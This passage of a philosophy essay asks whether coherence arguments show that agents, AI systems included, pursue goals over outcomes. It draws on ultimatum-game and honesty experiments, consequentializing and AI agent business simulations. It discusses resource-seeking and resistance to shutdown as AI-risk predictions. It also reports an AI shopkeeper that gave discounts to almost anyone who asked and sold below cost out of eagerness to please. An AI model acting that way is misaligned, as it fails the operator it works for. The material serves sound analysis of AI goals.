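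Small stakes don't explain why people reject offers. One experiment in Indonesia used a sum worth about three months' income to the participants. Falk reports in the lecture slides *Bargaining experiments* that responders there rejected offers about as readily at high stakes as at low ones, and that some participants in another experiment turned down as much as $30. Willingness to reject varies between societies. In a comparison Falk includes, Tsimané responders in Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, while Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea rejected 10 of 25.

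A responder in the ultimatum game may reject an offer only because they dislike having less than the proposer. The final division of money is an outcome in the narrow sense, so a rejection by itself is not evidence of a non-outcome reason.

### A theory in which only payoffs matter

Fehr and Schmidt built a theory on that dislike. If person *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other person receives *x*ⱼ, then *i*'s utility is

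Uᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much the person minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. The theory assumes that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose the proposer offers to keep eight units and give the responder two. Accepting has a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting has a utility of 0, so the responder rejects if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, she rejects any share of the total below α/(1 + 2α). Someone with an α of 1 insists on at least a third, and would give up a dollar to take two dollars away from someone who has more than she does.

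To fit the known results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0 and accept any offer, 30% have an α of 0.5 and insist on at least a quarter, 30% have an α of 1, and 10% have an α of 4 and insist on at least four-ninths. They then asked whether this same mix of people would produce the behavior observed in other games.

The theory predicts behavior under competition well. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers bid for a single responder, who could accept only the best offer. After five or six rounds the responder was getting essentially the whole sum. The theory predicts this even for people who hate inequality, although it looks like pure self-interest. A bidder can't make the result equal by holding back, because somebody else will win, so each would rather win. The result is similar when several responders compete for one proposer's offer. If five people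 are drawn from the assumed population, there is an 83% chance that at least one has an α of 0. That person will accept any offer, so the others gain nothing by refusing. In the experiment with competing responders, 71% of them were willing to accept an offer of zero by the last round.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory does less well when one person alone decides how much to give another. It predicts that people will give either half or nothing, but in one such experiment about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that a curved version of their formula would fix this.

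Everyone in this theory is outcome-directed. They give up money, sometimes a lot of it, because they care how much each person ends up with. Yet someone who saw them only in the competitive games would conclude that they wanted only money.

### The offer the proposer did not make

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether payoffs alone explain why people give up money. Every responder considered an offer of eight for the proposer and two for the responder, but the experiment varied what else the proposer could have offered. The alternatives included five each, two for the proposer and eight for the responder, and ten for the proposer and nothing for the responder.

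Whatever alternative the proposer passed over, accepting the offer gives the proposer eight and the responder two, and rejecting it gives both nothing. A responder with an α of 0.5 gets a utility of −1 from accepting, so she should reject the offer in every version. One with an α of 0.2 gets 0.8, so she should always accept. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% would reject the offer in every version. Any other theory based only on final payoffs also predicts the same rejection rate across versions, though perhaps not 70%.

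Falk and colleagues found that the rates varied systematically with the alternative. They concluded that economists should not define an action's utility by its consequences alone, without regard to what else was possible.

In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) ran a larger experiment of the same kind online, with students in Hamburg. Each of the 427 responders decided in advance which offers to accept in twelve games, all of which included the split of eight and two. These are the results for four of the games.

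| What else the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected eight and two | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five each | 245 | 57% |
| A split that favoured the responder | 204 | 48% |
| Nothing else | 152 | 36% |
| Less for the responder | 137 | 32% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are too large to be. More than a third of responders gave up their two units even when the proposer had no choice, so many people care about the payoffs themselves. When the proposer could have split the money evenly, the share was 21 percentage points higher. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (1999), the working paper that preceded the 2003 article, similarly reports that theories combining payoffs and intentions fit the data, while theories based on only one of them fail.

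Although two units were worth four euros, rejecting them in the Hamburg experiment cost a responder at most about three cents on average, because the researchers paid only about one responder in ten, and only for one randomly chosen game. The Indonesian result makes it less likely that people reject only when it costs them almost nothing, though that experiment didn't vary the proposer's alternatives. In two other experiments, from 2002 and 2007, responders also reacted to what the proposer could have offered. Dean (2017), in *Inequality Aversion vs Fairness*, describes the 2002 experiment, which compared an ordinary game over $20 with a version in which the proposer could offer at most $4.

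Fehr and Schmidt anticipated part of the problem. They discuss an experiment in which either the proposer or a random device chose the offer, and responders demanded more when the proposer chose. They reply that α might partly measure a wish to punish bad intentions, since people usually infer intentions from unequal results. If so, α can differ between chance and deliberate offers, but it should stay the same across games in which proposers choose deliberately. The experiment with eight and two undermines this reply, because the proposer chose deliberately both when the alternative was five each and when it was ten and nothing. But Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies that found no sign that people react to intentions.

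Researchers understand less well why the alternative matters. One model, by Falk and Fischbacher, treats an unequal offer as less unkind if the kinder alternative would have left the proposer with less than the responder. This would explain why fewer people rejected an eight-two split when the alternative favoured the responder. But the model also predicted equal rejection rates in five Hamburg games that gave the proposer four options, and the actual rates ranged from 48% to 62%. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* disputes the broader assumption that punishing unkindness and rewarding kindness come from a single preference for fairness.

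Whatever the explanation, a responder who cares what else the proposer could have offered need not have circular preferences. Suppose she scores each result by the units she receives, minus three if she accepts less than half when the proposer could have split the money evenly. If the proposer passed over an even split, accepting two units scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, so she rejects. If the proposer had no alternative, accepting scores 2, so she accepts. Her ranking, like the debtor's, can't contain a cycle. She also values money, since an extra unit raises her score in either situation. She would accept four units even from a proposer who had passed over an even split.

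### Reporting a die roll that nobody saw

Responders in the ultimatum game react to what someone else did, while experiments on lying test whether people also care about what they do themselves. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number. Reports of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual report. The average payment would be 2.50 francs if everyone told the truth and 5 francs if everyone claimed the maximum.

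The payment depends on the report, not the roll, so someone who cared only about how much money she and the researchers ended up with would have no reason to let the roll affect her report. She might always report a five to get the money, or always a six to save the researchers theirs. If many people report ones and twos, the natural explanation is that they care whether the report is true.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies with designs like this one. The data cover 429 versions of the experiment and more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They found that participants gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They also note that behaviour in these experiments correlates well with cheating outside the laboratory.

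In the original game, giving up three-quarters of the possible gain would mean an average payment of about 3.13 francs. We can't tell from that average alone how many people lied. It would be about 3.13 francs if a quarter of participants always claimed a five and the rest were honest, and 3.17 francs if everyone who rolled a six claimed a four and nobody else lied. The distribution of reports would distinguish the two cases, because about 38% of reports would be fives in the first case and a third would be fours in the second.

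Abeler and colleagues compared many possible explanations with the evidence and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest. A made-up example shows how these motives differ. Suppose lying feels as bad to a participant as losing 2.50 francs. Suspicion feels as bad to her as losing 4 francs times the probability that an observer would think her report false. Observers would doubt half of all reports of five, a fifth of reports of four and no lower reports.

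If she rolls a six, telling the truth earns her nothing. Claiming a five is worth 5 − 2.50 − 2 = 0.50 francs to her, and claiming a four is worth 4 − 2.50 − 0.80 = 0.70, so she claims a four. If she rolls a one, she tells the truth, because earning one franc honestly is worth more to her than either lie. If she cared only about suspicion, she would claim a four whatever she rolled. If she cared only about being honest, she would claim a five after rolling a six, a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth.

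Only the wish to be honest resembles the debtor's reason, because it concerns a fact about the history, whether the participant's report matches the roll. The wish to be seen as honest concerns what other people believe, which is a state of the world. A participant with only this wish would be content if she lied and everyone believed her. The three-quarters figure covers both motives, so it doesn't measure how much money people give up for non-outcome reasons. Some participants may also be protecting their self-image as honest people, which an opponent could count as another outcome.

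The figure is also an average for one kind of task. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig analysed 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* because earlier findings about when people cheat were unclear and partly contradictory. In some of these experiments, one person could mislead another.

### What the participants wanted the money for

These experiments are better evidence of why people give money up than of why they want it. A student in Hamburg who turned down four euros might otherwise have spent them on lunch. If so, she had a goal over an outcome, and the proposer's conduct limited what she would accept in pursuing it. She is not a counterexample to the claim that valuing a resource requires having goals over outcomes. A counterexample would have to be someone like the debtor, whose reason for wanting the money is about an act.

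The responder's choices do count against a different assumption, that people who care about money care only about how much of it everyone ends up with. This assumption is close to Shah's condition about how resources are used. An observer who relied on it would estimate one α for her when the proposer could have offered five each and a different α when the proposer had no alternative, even though her values had not changed.

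People may also give away some money to avoid losing the rest. In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. Falk reports that in the last five rounds of one experiment with this game, every proposer made the selfish offer that standard theory predicts. This suggests that many proposers in the ultimatum game offer close to half mainly because they fear losing the rest.

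People are also less consistent than the agents in money pump arguments. In Hamburg, 30 responders accepted a split of eight and two when the proposer had no alternative, but rejected it when the proposer had chosen it over an option that was worse for the responder. The proposer doesn't seem to have done anything to deserve this, so carelessness seems a likelier explanation than a principle. Some of the other switches between games may also be careless, but carelessness alone would not make rejection so much more common when an even split was available.

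An experiment closer to the debtor's case would let people who owe money earn enough to repay it, and offer to have a stranger repay it for some of them. People who share the debtor's reason should refuse the offer and keep earning, while the rest should accept it and stop.

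## Does redescribing every reason as an outcome rescue the argument?

If a debtor refuses to let a stranger repay her loan, a defender of the argument can still say that she is choosing between outcomes and prefers the one in which she has paid the debt herself. We can treat any non-outcome reason this way by writing it into the description of the outcome. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*. It interests them because consequentialism holds that an act is right if it has the best outcome, and if we can rewrite every moral view as a version of consequentialism, it is hard to see what consequentialism rules out.

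### How to turn a duty into an outcome

In 1993, James Dreier published the standard method for redescribing reasons as outcomes, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. We take whatever features of an action a theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, we call a broken promise a bad consequence, and the stricter the theory, the worse we call it. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, the instruction that each agent should treat her own lies as infinitely bad. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that we can do this with any plausible theory.

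The recipe needs a broad sense of "outcome". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count as an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. Even this broad sense doesn't account for Abbey, who refuses to break her promise even though breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs, because two broken promises are presumably worse than one. The usual solution is to let each agent have her own ranking of outcomes. Abbey ranks the world where she keeps her promise and the others break theirs above the world where she breaks hers and they keep theirs, but a bystander need not.

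The scores we gave the debtor with 100 units already rank outcomes in this broad sense, because each score depended on both what the debtor did and how many units it had left.

Dreier and another philosopher, Jennie Louise, think that a moral theory and its redescribed version are the same theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If they are right, the defender gains nothing from the redescription, because "the debtor prefers outcomes in which it pays its own debts" is just another way of writing "the debtor thinks it must pay its own debts", and both support the same predictions.

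The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that redescription works in reverse. If we combine the Kantian view that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity with the claim that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, the result agrees with utilitarianism about every act. Similarly, we could describe an agent that wants as many debts repaid as possible as having a duty to do whatever gets the most debts repaid. We wouldn't conclude from this that the agent has no goals over outcomes. It seems just as wrong to conclude that the debtor has such goals because we can redescribe its reason to repay as an outcome.

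Portmore has a more ambitious reason for redescribing reasons as outcomes. He thinks an agent's reasons for acting derive from its reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Ross took the opposite view, that if a broken promise is bad at all, it is bad because breaking it was wrong. They disagree about which explains the other, so an agent's choices alone won't settle the question. But even if Portmore is right, the outcomes in his theory include acts, and a debtor that prefers such an outcome still has no reason to accept its aunt's help.

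### Moral views that resist

Brown set out to show that redescription has limits, even under a definition of consequentialism that he made as permissive as he thought reasonable. In his model, a choice consists of a person and a finite set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A moral view picks out the permitted worlds in every choice. It counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permitted worlds in each choice are always the highest-ranked in that choice. Brown proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions, each of which rules out some familiar moral views.

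The first condition is that, given the same set of worlds, every person may choose the same ones. Suppose that in one world you default on a debt and I pay mine, and in another I default and you pay. A rule that everyone must pay their own debts requires you to choose the second world and me to choose the first, so no single ranking of worlds fits us both. We could instead rank pairs of a world and a person. Brown replies that too many rankings would then fit. Nobody has to choose between one world from your position and another from mine, so we can reorder those pairs without changing any verdict, and there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, arguing that a consequentialist theory can be consistent with such rules even if value is the same for everyone.

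The second condition is that every choice must include a permitted option. People who believe in absolute duties may deny this, for example when someone has made two promises and can't keep both. A complete, non-circular ranking of finitely many worlds always has something at the top, so it can't make every option wrong. One proposed solution is a circular ranking, in which each option ranks below another. It would be strange for a defender of money pumps to accept this solution, since it preserves the idea that agents rank outcomes by allowing the circular rankings that money pumps are supposed to rule out.

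Under the third condition, which Brown calls dominance, if one world is permitted and another is forbidden in the same choice, the second must be forbidden whenever the first is available. Consider someone who thinks it is enough to produce 80% as much well-being as the best option would. Offered 80, 100 or 120 units of well-being, she must produce at least 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is not. Offered 60, 80 or 100, she must produce at least 80, so both 80 and 100 are permitted. This violates dominance, because 80 becomes permitted when 120 is unavailable, even though 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of worlds can reproduce this pattern.

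These limits matter less for predicting what a single agent will do. The first condition concerns whether everyone can share a ranking, but the debtor needs only its own. The second concerns what is permitted, but an agent with no permitted option still does something. Someone determined to redescribe every reason as an outcome can avoid the remaining condition, dominance, by including the available alternatives in the description of the outcome, so that "80 when 120 was available" differs from "80 when 100 was the most available". Brown objects, as before, that too many rankings would fit. His model also treats any set of worlds as a possible choice, which he admits is unrealistic. A complete history of the world includes what the agent could have done at each point, so the same history would never appear in two different choices, and an agent's choices among histories could never conflict.

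### A robot that twitches perfectly

Shah took advantage of this in his 2018 post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose we know what a robot would do after every possible history of the world so far. We can then define a utility function over complete histories *h*:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action the robot takes in *h* is the one it would in fact take at that point,
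U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a broken robot twitches left, right and right. With two possible twitches at each of three steps, there are eight possible histories. The robot maximises a function that gives 1 to left-right-right and 0 to the other seven. The same works for the diner who paid a cent to trade through a series of pizza toppings and back to the one she started with. If the history in which she pays and ends up with mushroom scores 1, and keeping her cent scores 0, she has made no mistake.

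AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the twitching robot as a creature that only wants to make the right twitch in each situation, where a situation is the whole history up to that point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the idea to every object. A stone, for instance, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of what it does and 0 to any others.

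We can write such a function only once we know what the robot does, so the function can't help us predict it. After twitching left, right and right, the robot might twitch left or right next. One utility function gives 1 to left-right-right-left and another gives 1 to left-right-right-right, and nothing we have seen favours either. Brown is pleased that Dreier's recipe fails for some moral views, because a consequentialism that agreed with every moral view would have no content. The claim that every agent pursues outcomes also has no content if outcomes are complete histories.

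In the narrow sense of "outcome", the claim that a chain of means always ends in an outcome could be false, and the debtor appears to be an exception. The wide sense removes the exception, but the claim is then true however agents behave, so it can't help us predict what they will do. The table shows how this affects the prediction that they will seek resources.

| Agent | Does it have a goal over outcomes in the narrow sense? | Does it maximise some function of histories? | Does it have a use for ever more money? |
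|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as many debts repaid as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes, while anyone is in debt |
| Must repay its own debts | Apparently not | Yes | Only as far as its own debts might require |
| Twitches at random | No | Yes | No |

Only the third column is the same for all three agents, so it doesn't help us predict which will accumulate money or resist being switched off. If the robot breaks down after its third twitch, the history in which it breaks down is the one that scores 1. Omohundro's prediction about resources depends on the second column, so an argument that establishes the third column and then relies on the second changes the meaning of "outcome" partway through.

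A defender could escape the dilemma by defining "outcome" to leave out enough of the history that the claim isn't trivial, but keep enough that it is true. There are two serious attempts at such a definition, although neither was designed to answer this dilemma.

### Differences that a rational agent may care about

The first comes from Gustafsson, who needs to limit redescription to protect his own argument. Schick replied that an agent might feel differently about annotating with nine credits and annotating with nine *when it could have had ten*. If it disliked the second enough, it would refuse the broker's offer. Gustafsson argues that if agents could distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, we could excuse any series of choices this way, and a ban on circular preferences would rule nothing out.

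His solution is the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*. We should treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. He argues separately that rationality requires indifference between having nine credits and having nine credits when one could have had ten. If so, the two descriptions refer to the same outcome, and the agent can't use the difference between them to avoid the pump.

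The principle does allow some facts about what else was available to matter indirectly. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, so he seems to care about his alternatives. On Gustafsson's view, he may rationally care about the cowardice. We should therefore distinguish staying at home as a coward from staying at home without being one, whatever the alternative was. If Maurice's preferences among staying at home without cowardice, going to Rome and going mountaineering still form a circle, someone can build a money pump from them, because all three options could be available at once.

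Gustafsson also considers an objection about sugar in coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires indifference whenever two cups taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three, which is impossible because sameness is transitive. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, since only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. So rationality doesn't require indifference between one lump and two, and they are different outcomes.

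This answer seems to work, but a more serious limitation is that we can apply the principle only if we already know which differences a rational agent is allowed to care about. Suppose the neighbour gets twenty dollars either from the debtor or from its aunt, and everyone ends up with the same amount of money in both cases. If a rational agent may care who pays, these are two outcomes, and "outcome" is wide enough to include the debtor's duty. They are one outcome only if it is irrational to care who pays. But someone who assumes that has already decided that the debtor's reason is no good, which the argument about outcomes was supposed to help establish.

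We run into the same difficulty with the robot. To treat left-right-right and left-right-left as one outcome, we would have to call it irrational to prefer one pattern of movements to another for its own sake. A dancer could have that preference, even though it may seem obviously irrational for a broken robot.

None of this undermines Gustafsson's argument, which doesn't try to show that rational agents care only about states of the world. His final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and he only needs to rule out the agent inventing a new outcome whenever a money pump would exploit it. We can accept his principle and agree that the debtor's circular preferences over tasks are irrational without concluding that the debtor has goals over outcomes in the narrow sense.

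### Value only at the end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) takes a simpler approach, in which the agent values only the final state. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and at each step its current state and action determine the next state. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state at each step. The paper proves that some policies can't be the best way to pursue any values over final states, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

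A case with three states shows why. Imagine a delivery cart that can stand at depot A, B or C. It has two steps, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to either of the other depots. Its policy is always to stay put. Let *v*(A) be the value of ending at depot A, and so on. A cart that starts at A stays there, although it could have ended at B or C. This is the best policy only if

*v*(A) ≥ *v*(B) and *v*(A) ≥ *v*(C).

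A cart that starts at B also stays put, so *v*(B) must be at least as great as *v*(A) and *v*(C). For the same reason, *v*(C) must be at least as great as the other two. These conditions can all hold only if

*v*(A) = *v*(B) = *v*(C).

If A were worth 3, B 2 and C 1, the cart that stayed at C would get 1 when it could have had 3. The general theorem extends this reasoning to any policy that sometimes leads to one final state and sometimes to another when both were within reach. Such a policy is optimal only if the two states have the same value. When a chain of such pairs links all the final states, they must all have the same value.

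Suppose the cart also gets a reward of 10 for each step at which it stays put, and keep the final values at 3, 2 and 1. A cart at C that stays for both steps gets 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. If it moves to A and then stays there, it gets 0 + 10 + 3 = 13. Staying put is now best from every depot, even though the final states differ in value. If we instead gave 10 for each move from A to B, B to C or C to A, going round in a circle would be best. We can make any policy optimal by rewarding each action it prescribes, as long as the reward is greater than the largest difference between final values, which here is 2. Departing from the policy then loses more reward than it can gain in final value. This is Shah's construction again, with the utility given step by step.

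Wentworth and Lorell also point this out, and say the theorem depends on having no rewards along the way. They compare goals to electric charges. Enough charges in the right places can produce almost any electric field near them, but physics restricts what the field can look like in empty space. Similarly, an agent can make any choices when it is close to the things it cares about. Consistency restricts its choices only further away, when it is acting now for the sake of something later.

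The theorem involves no trades, no swindler and no resource. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as an advantage, because people often object to money pumps by saying that nobody will really try to exploit them. But the theorem assumes a goal over outcomes, so it can't be used to derive one. Its agent values the final state and nothing else, whereas an ordinary money pump starts with an agent that minds losing a cent and leaves open why it minds. The theorem shows which policies would serve a goal over outcomes, but not that an agent has such a goal, since a cart that always stays put might simply care about staying put.

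The theorem is also less closely tied to narrow outcomes than it first appears. The same reasoning applies if an agent values something that happens at one later step, as long as the steps before it carry no reward of their own. For example, a debtor whose payment is due in a year spends most of that year saving for a later act, and it may be unable to pay if it moves its savings around inconsistently. The theorem restricts the debtor's saving for the same reason it restricts the cart, which is that the choice is distant from the thing the agent values. That thing can be an act as well as a state of the world.

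States can also contain records of the past. Suppose the final state includes a log of the cart's moves, and we value each final state by the number of steps at which the log shows the cart staying put. Staying put is then optimal even though the final states aren't equally good. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a cart with an accurate log can no longer reach every final state from every earlier one. So restricting value to final states excludes facts about history only if the states contain no records of them, and we again need some way to decide what to leave out.

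Even with such records, valuing final states doesn't quite capture the debtor's reason. An agent that valued a bank statement showing it had paid would be satisfied with a convincing forgery, but the debtor wouldn't be, because it would know it still owed the money.

The theorem is also limited to agents that always know which state they are in and what each action will do. Wentworth and Lorell consider this the main reason to call the theorem a toy. They say their proof fails completely for an agent that is unsure of its current state, as any real system would be.

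### Are goals about history too complex to learn?

In 2025 the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Jeremy Gillen debated online, with others, how broadly the argument about AI was meant to define "outcome". Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and some others expected powerful AI systems to be pure consequentialists, by which he meant that they would care only about future states of the world. Gillen thought this was far too strong a view to attribute to Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky usually states the goal before he argues for consistency, as he does with Robert's wish to save lives.

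Gillen also mentioned a passage about people who value feeling certain while making a decision. Yudkowsky doesn't call this preference improper, but he doubts that the feeling is worth much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. Gillen says we expect advanced AI systems to have particular kinds of goals mainly because people want systems that are useful for many tasks and can overcome many obstacles, and that we apply arguments about consistency only after that. Gillen didn't persuade Byrnes about what Yudkowsky believed, but Byrnes added a caveat to his article, and Gillen thought he and Byrnes roughly agreed about AI itself.

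Another participant argued that clever AI systems would have utility functions over the whole course of events, and that Yudkowsky's "consequentialism" already covered this. He suggested that Byrnes find a new word for caring only about the far future. Byrnes saw no need to, and replied that we can put any preference into a utility function, so saying that a system has one implies nothing about its behaviour until we add some restriction. He seems clearly right about this. We can choose to call history-based goals consequentialist, but then we can't infer that a system will seek resources just because it is consequentialist.

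The same participant had a better argument that doesn't depend on the word. He accepted that an agent could have goals about history, but said that pointing out this possibility isn't enough. A utility function with the properties someone wants may turn out to be very complicated when they try to write it down, and training is less likely to produce complicated goals than simple ones. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written such a function down. This reply replaces the claim that every capable agent must have goals over outcomes with a claim about which goals are likely.

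Complexity does count heavily against some of Shah's functions. For example, a robot's next twitch might depend in an arbitrary way on its last 300 observations, each a yes or a no. Nobody could build a robot that stored a separate response to each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences, because that number, about 10⁹⁰, is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But a simple agent can have a complicated utility function. We could make a robot twitch unpredictably by connecting its motors to a random number generator. A utility function that assigns 1 only to the robot's actual history would have to list every twitch, yet the robot would be easy to build because it doesn't contain that function and never had to learn it. So the complexity of a utility function is evidence about what training will produce only if the system works by representing and pursuing that function, and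 consistency arguments alone don't show that it does.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the related argument that if it is a good idea for us to model an agent as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. This works well for the robot, since a utility function that contains the whole list of twitches is no more useful than the list. The debtor is different because a short description, "Repay your own creditors first, and then keep as much as you can", correctly predicts that it will guard its money, refuse its aunt's offer and decline to default for the sake of two strangers.

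The appeal to simplicity therefore helps the defender much more against the robot than against the debtor. "Get as many debts repaid as possible" and "repay the debts you owe" are about equally short, and only the first describes a goal over outcomes in the narrow sense. Some history-based goals may be much harder to specify, especially if they must cover every situation a powerful system might meet, and the objection could succeed against those. But this would have to be shown case by case, by comparing particular goals and the training that might produce them.

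## What follows for AI systems that economise on money, compute or time?

Training can make an AI system thrifty without giving it any use for what it saves. Suppose an agent with 100 compute credits is writing a report and stops after spending 40, although spending more would make the report slightly better. Its operator had asked it to spend no more than 40, it can use the remaining credits for a second report tomorrow, and its developers had trained it with a penalty for long answers. Any of these facts could explain why it stopped.

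The agent may be saving for its task. It wants tomorrow's report to be good, and the remaining 60 credits will help.

It may instead have a trained habit. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat responses that earned high rewards. Developers who want shorter answers can subtract a charge for each token, the word or piece of a word in which language models read and write. If the charge is λ per token, an answer of *n* tokens earns

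1 − λ*n* if it is correct, and −λ*n* if it is not.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and training subtracts 0.0001 per token, another 2,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.2. Using them therefore increases the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The penalty ends with training, but the agent may keep stopping early, like a person who grew up poor and still won't pay a cent more for a better slice of pizza.

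Or the agent may be obeying the limit, in which case it would stop at 40 even if it had no other use for credits and no tendency to write briefly.

An AI agent might save credits so that it can produce tomorrow's report, out of habit, or because it was told to. Only saving for the report clearly involves a goal over an outcome. An agent that saves purely out of habit doesn't value credits in the sense that a money pump requires. An agent that saves because it was told to might be obeying for the sake of some outcome, or because it believes it must do as it was told.

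### Separating the explanations

The operator can learn more by changing whether unused credits expire tonight and whether the limit applies. The table shows what the agent would spend today if each explanation were the only true one.

| Version of the task | Saving for tomorrow | Trained habit | Obeying the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 40, credits keep their value | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit of 40, credits expire | 100 | 40 | 40 |
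| No limit, credits keep their value | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| No limit, credits expire | 100 | 40 | 100 |

A real agent may have several of these motives. One that obeys limits and saves for later would spend 40 in the first three versions and 100 only in the last. If the operator never made both changes together, this agent would look exactly like one with a habit.

A habit can also be more flexible than the table assumes. If developers vary the charge during training and state it in the prompt, the system may learn to write more when the charge is low. It would then probably spend more when told that its credits expire, just as an agent saving for tomorrow would. Testing with an unfamiliar resource, such as twelve free courier deliveries to divide between the two reports, would help distinguish such a habit from a goal. A habit of writing short answers gives the agent no reason to save deliveries,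 but wanting the second report to be good does. Developers could also train two copies of a model, one with the charge and one without, and give both all four versions of the task.

To learn why an agent obeys a 40-credit spending limit, the operator could tell it that a sponsor will refund every credit it spends. An agent that obeys because it wants the operator to keep the money could then ignore the limit. One that believes it must follow instructions would still stop at 40, even if overspending once would make two other agents keep to their own limits.

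### What agents do when they run a business

Much of the recent evidence about AI agents and money comes from experiments in which language models run shops. The instructions usually make money the goal, so these experiments provide little evidence about why a model would want money without such instructions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the agent was instructed to maximise that balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. The agent can't spend the balance after the year ends, so a large balance shows that it pursued the goal it was given, but doesn't show that it wanted money for some further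 purpose.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built a larger simulation from the sales records of real vending machines. One agent manages 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan, and must maximise its net assets, which are its cash plus its unexpired stock valued at cost. It pays 35 yuan each day it sends staff to a machine. The researchers ran five models three times each and compared them with a simple program that restocks by fixed rules.

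| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Tool calls per day | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 22 | 0.60% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 9 | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 4 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 12 | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 6 | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 3 | 0.60% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock but made less than half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days. Other agents spent money with almost no benefit. DeepSeek once paid 35 yuan to have staff add four items to a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. Kimi ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse.

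The number of tool calls (the agent's queries and instructions to the system) comes closer to testing the explanations. All the models had the same daily allowance of interactions, and calls cost nothing in the formula for net assets. Kimi therefore had no evident reason to make three calls a day when GPT-6.1 Sol made 22 under the same allowance. A trained habit of stopping early would explain this, but so would a failure to see what more calls could achieve. Calls are also only a rough measure of effort, since one batch can restock many machines, and DeepSeek made three times as many calls as GLM but earned less.

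Shi and colleagues also estimated that GPT-6.1 Sol's processing cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's, or roughly $240 a run against $3 from their figures. GPT-6.1 Sol earned 2.9 times as much profit. At about seven yuan to the dollar, $240 is well under 1% of what it earned, so charging it for processing would not have changed its lead, and compute was the wrong resource to economise on here.

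The software around a model can also change how much it does. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated company whose investments pay off much later, tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both in a minimal set-up and in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. With the coding tools, the models took fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse. Someone who saw only the lower number of turns might have thought the models were trying to save time.

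In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an office shop that opened in 2025. It had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too eager to please. If so, training can make a system careless with money as well as thrifty.

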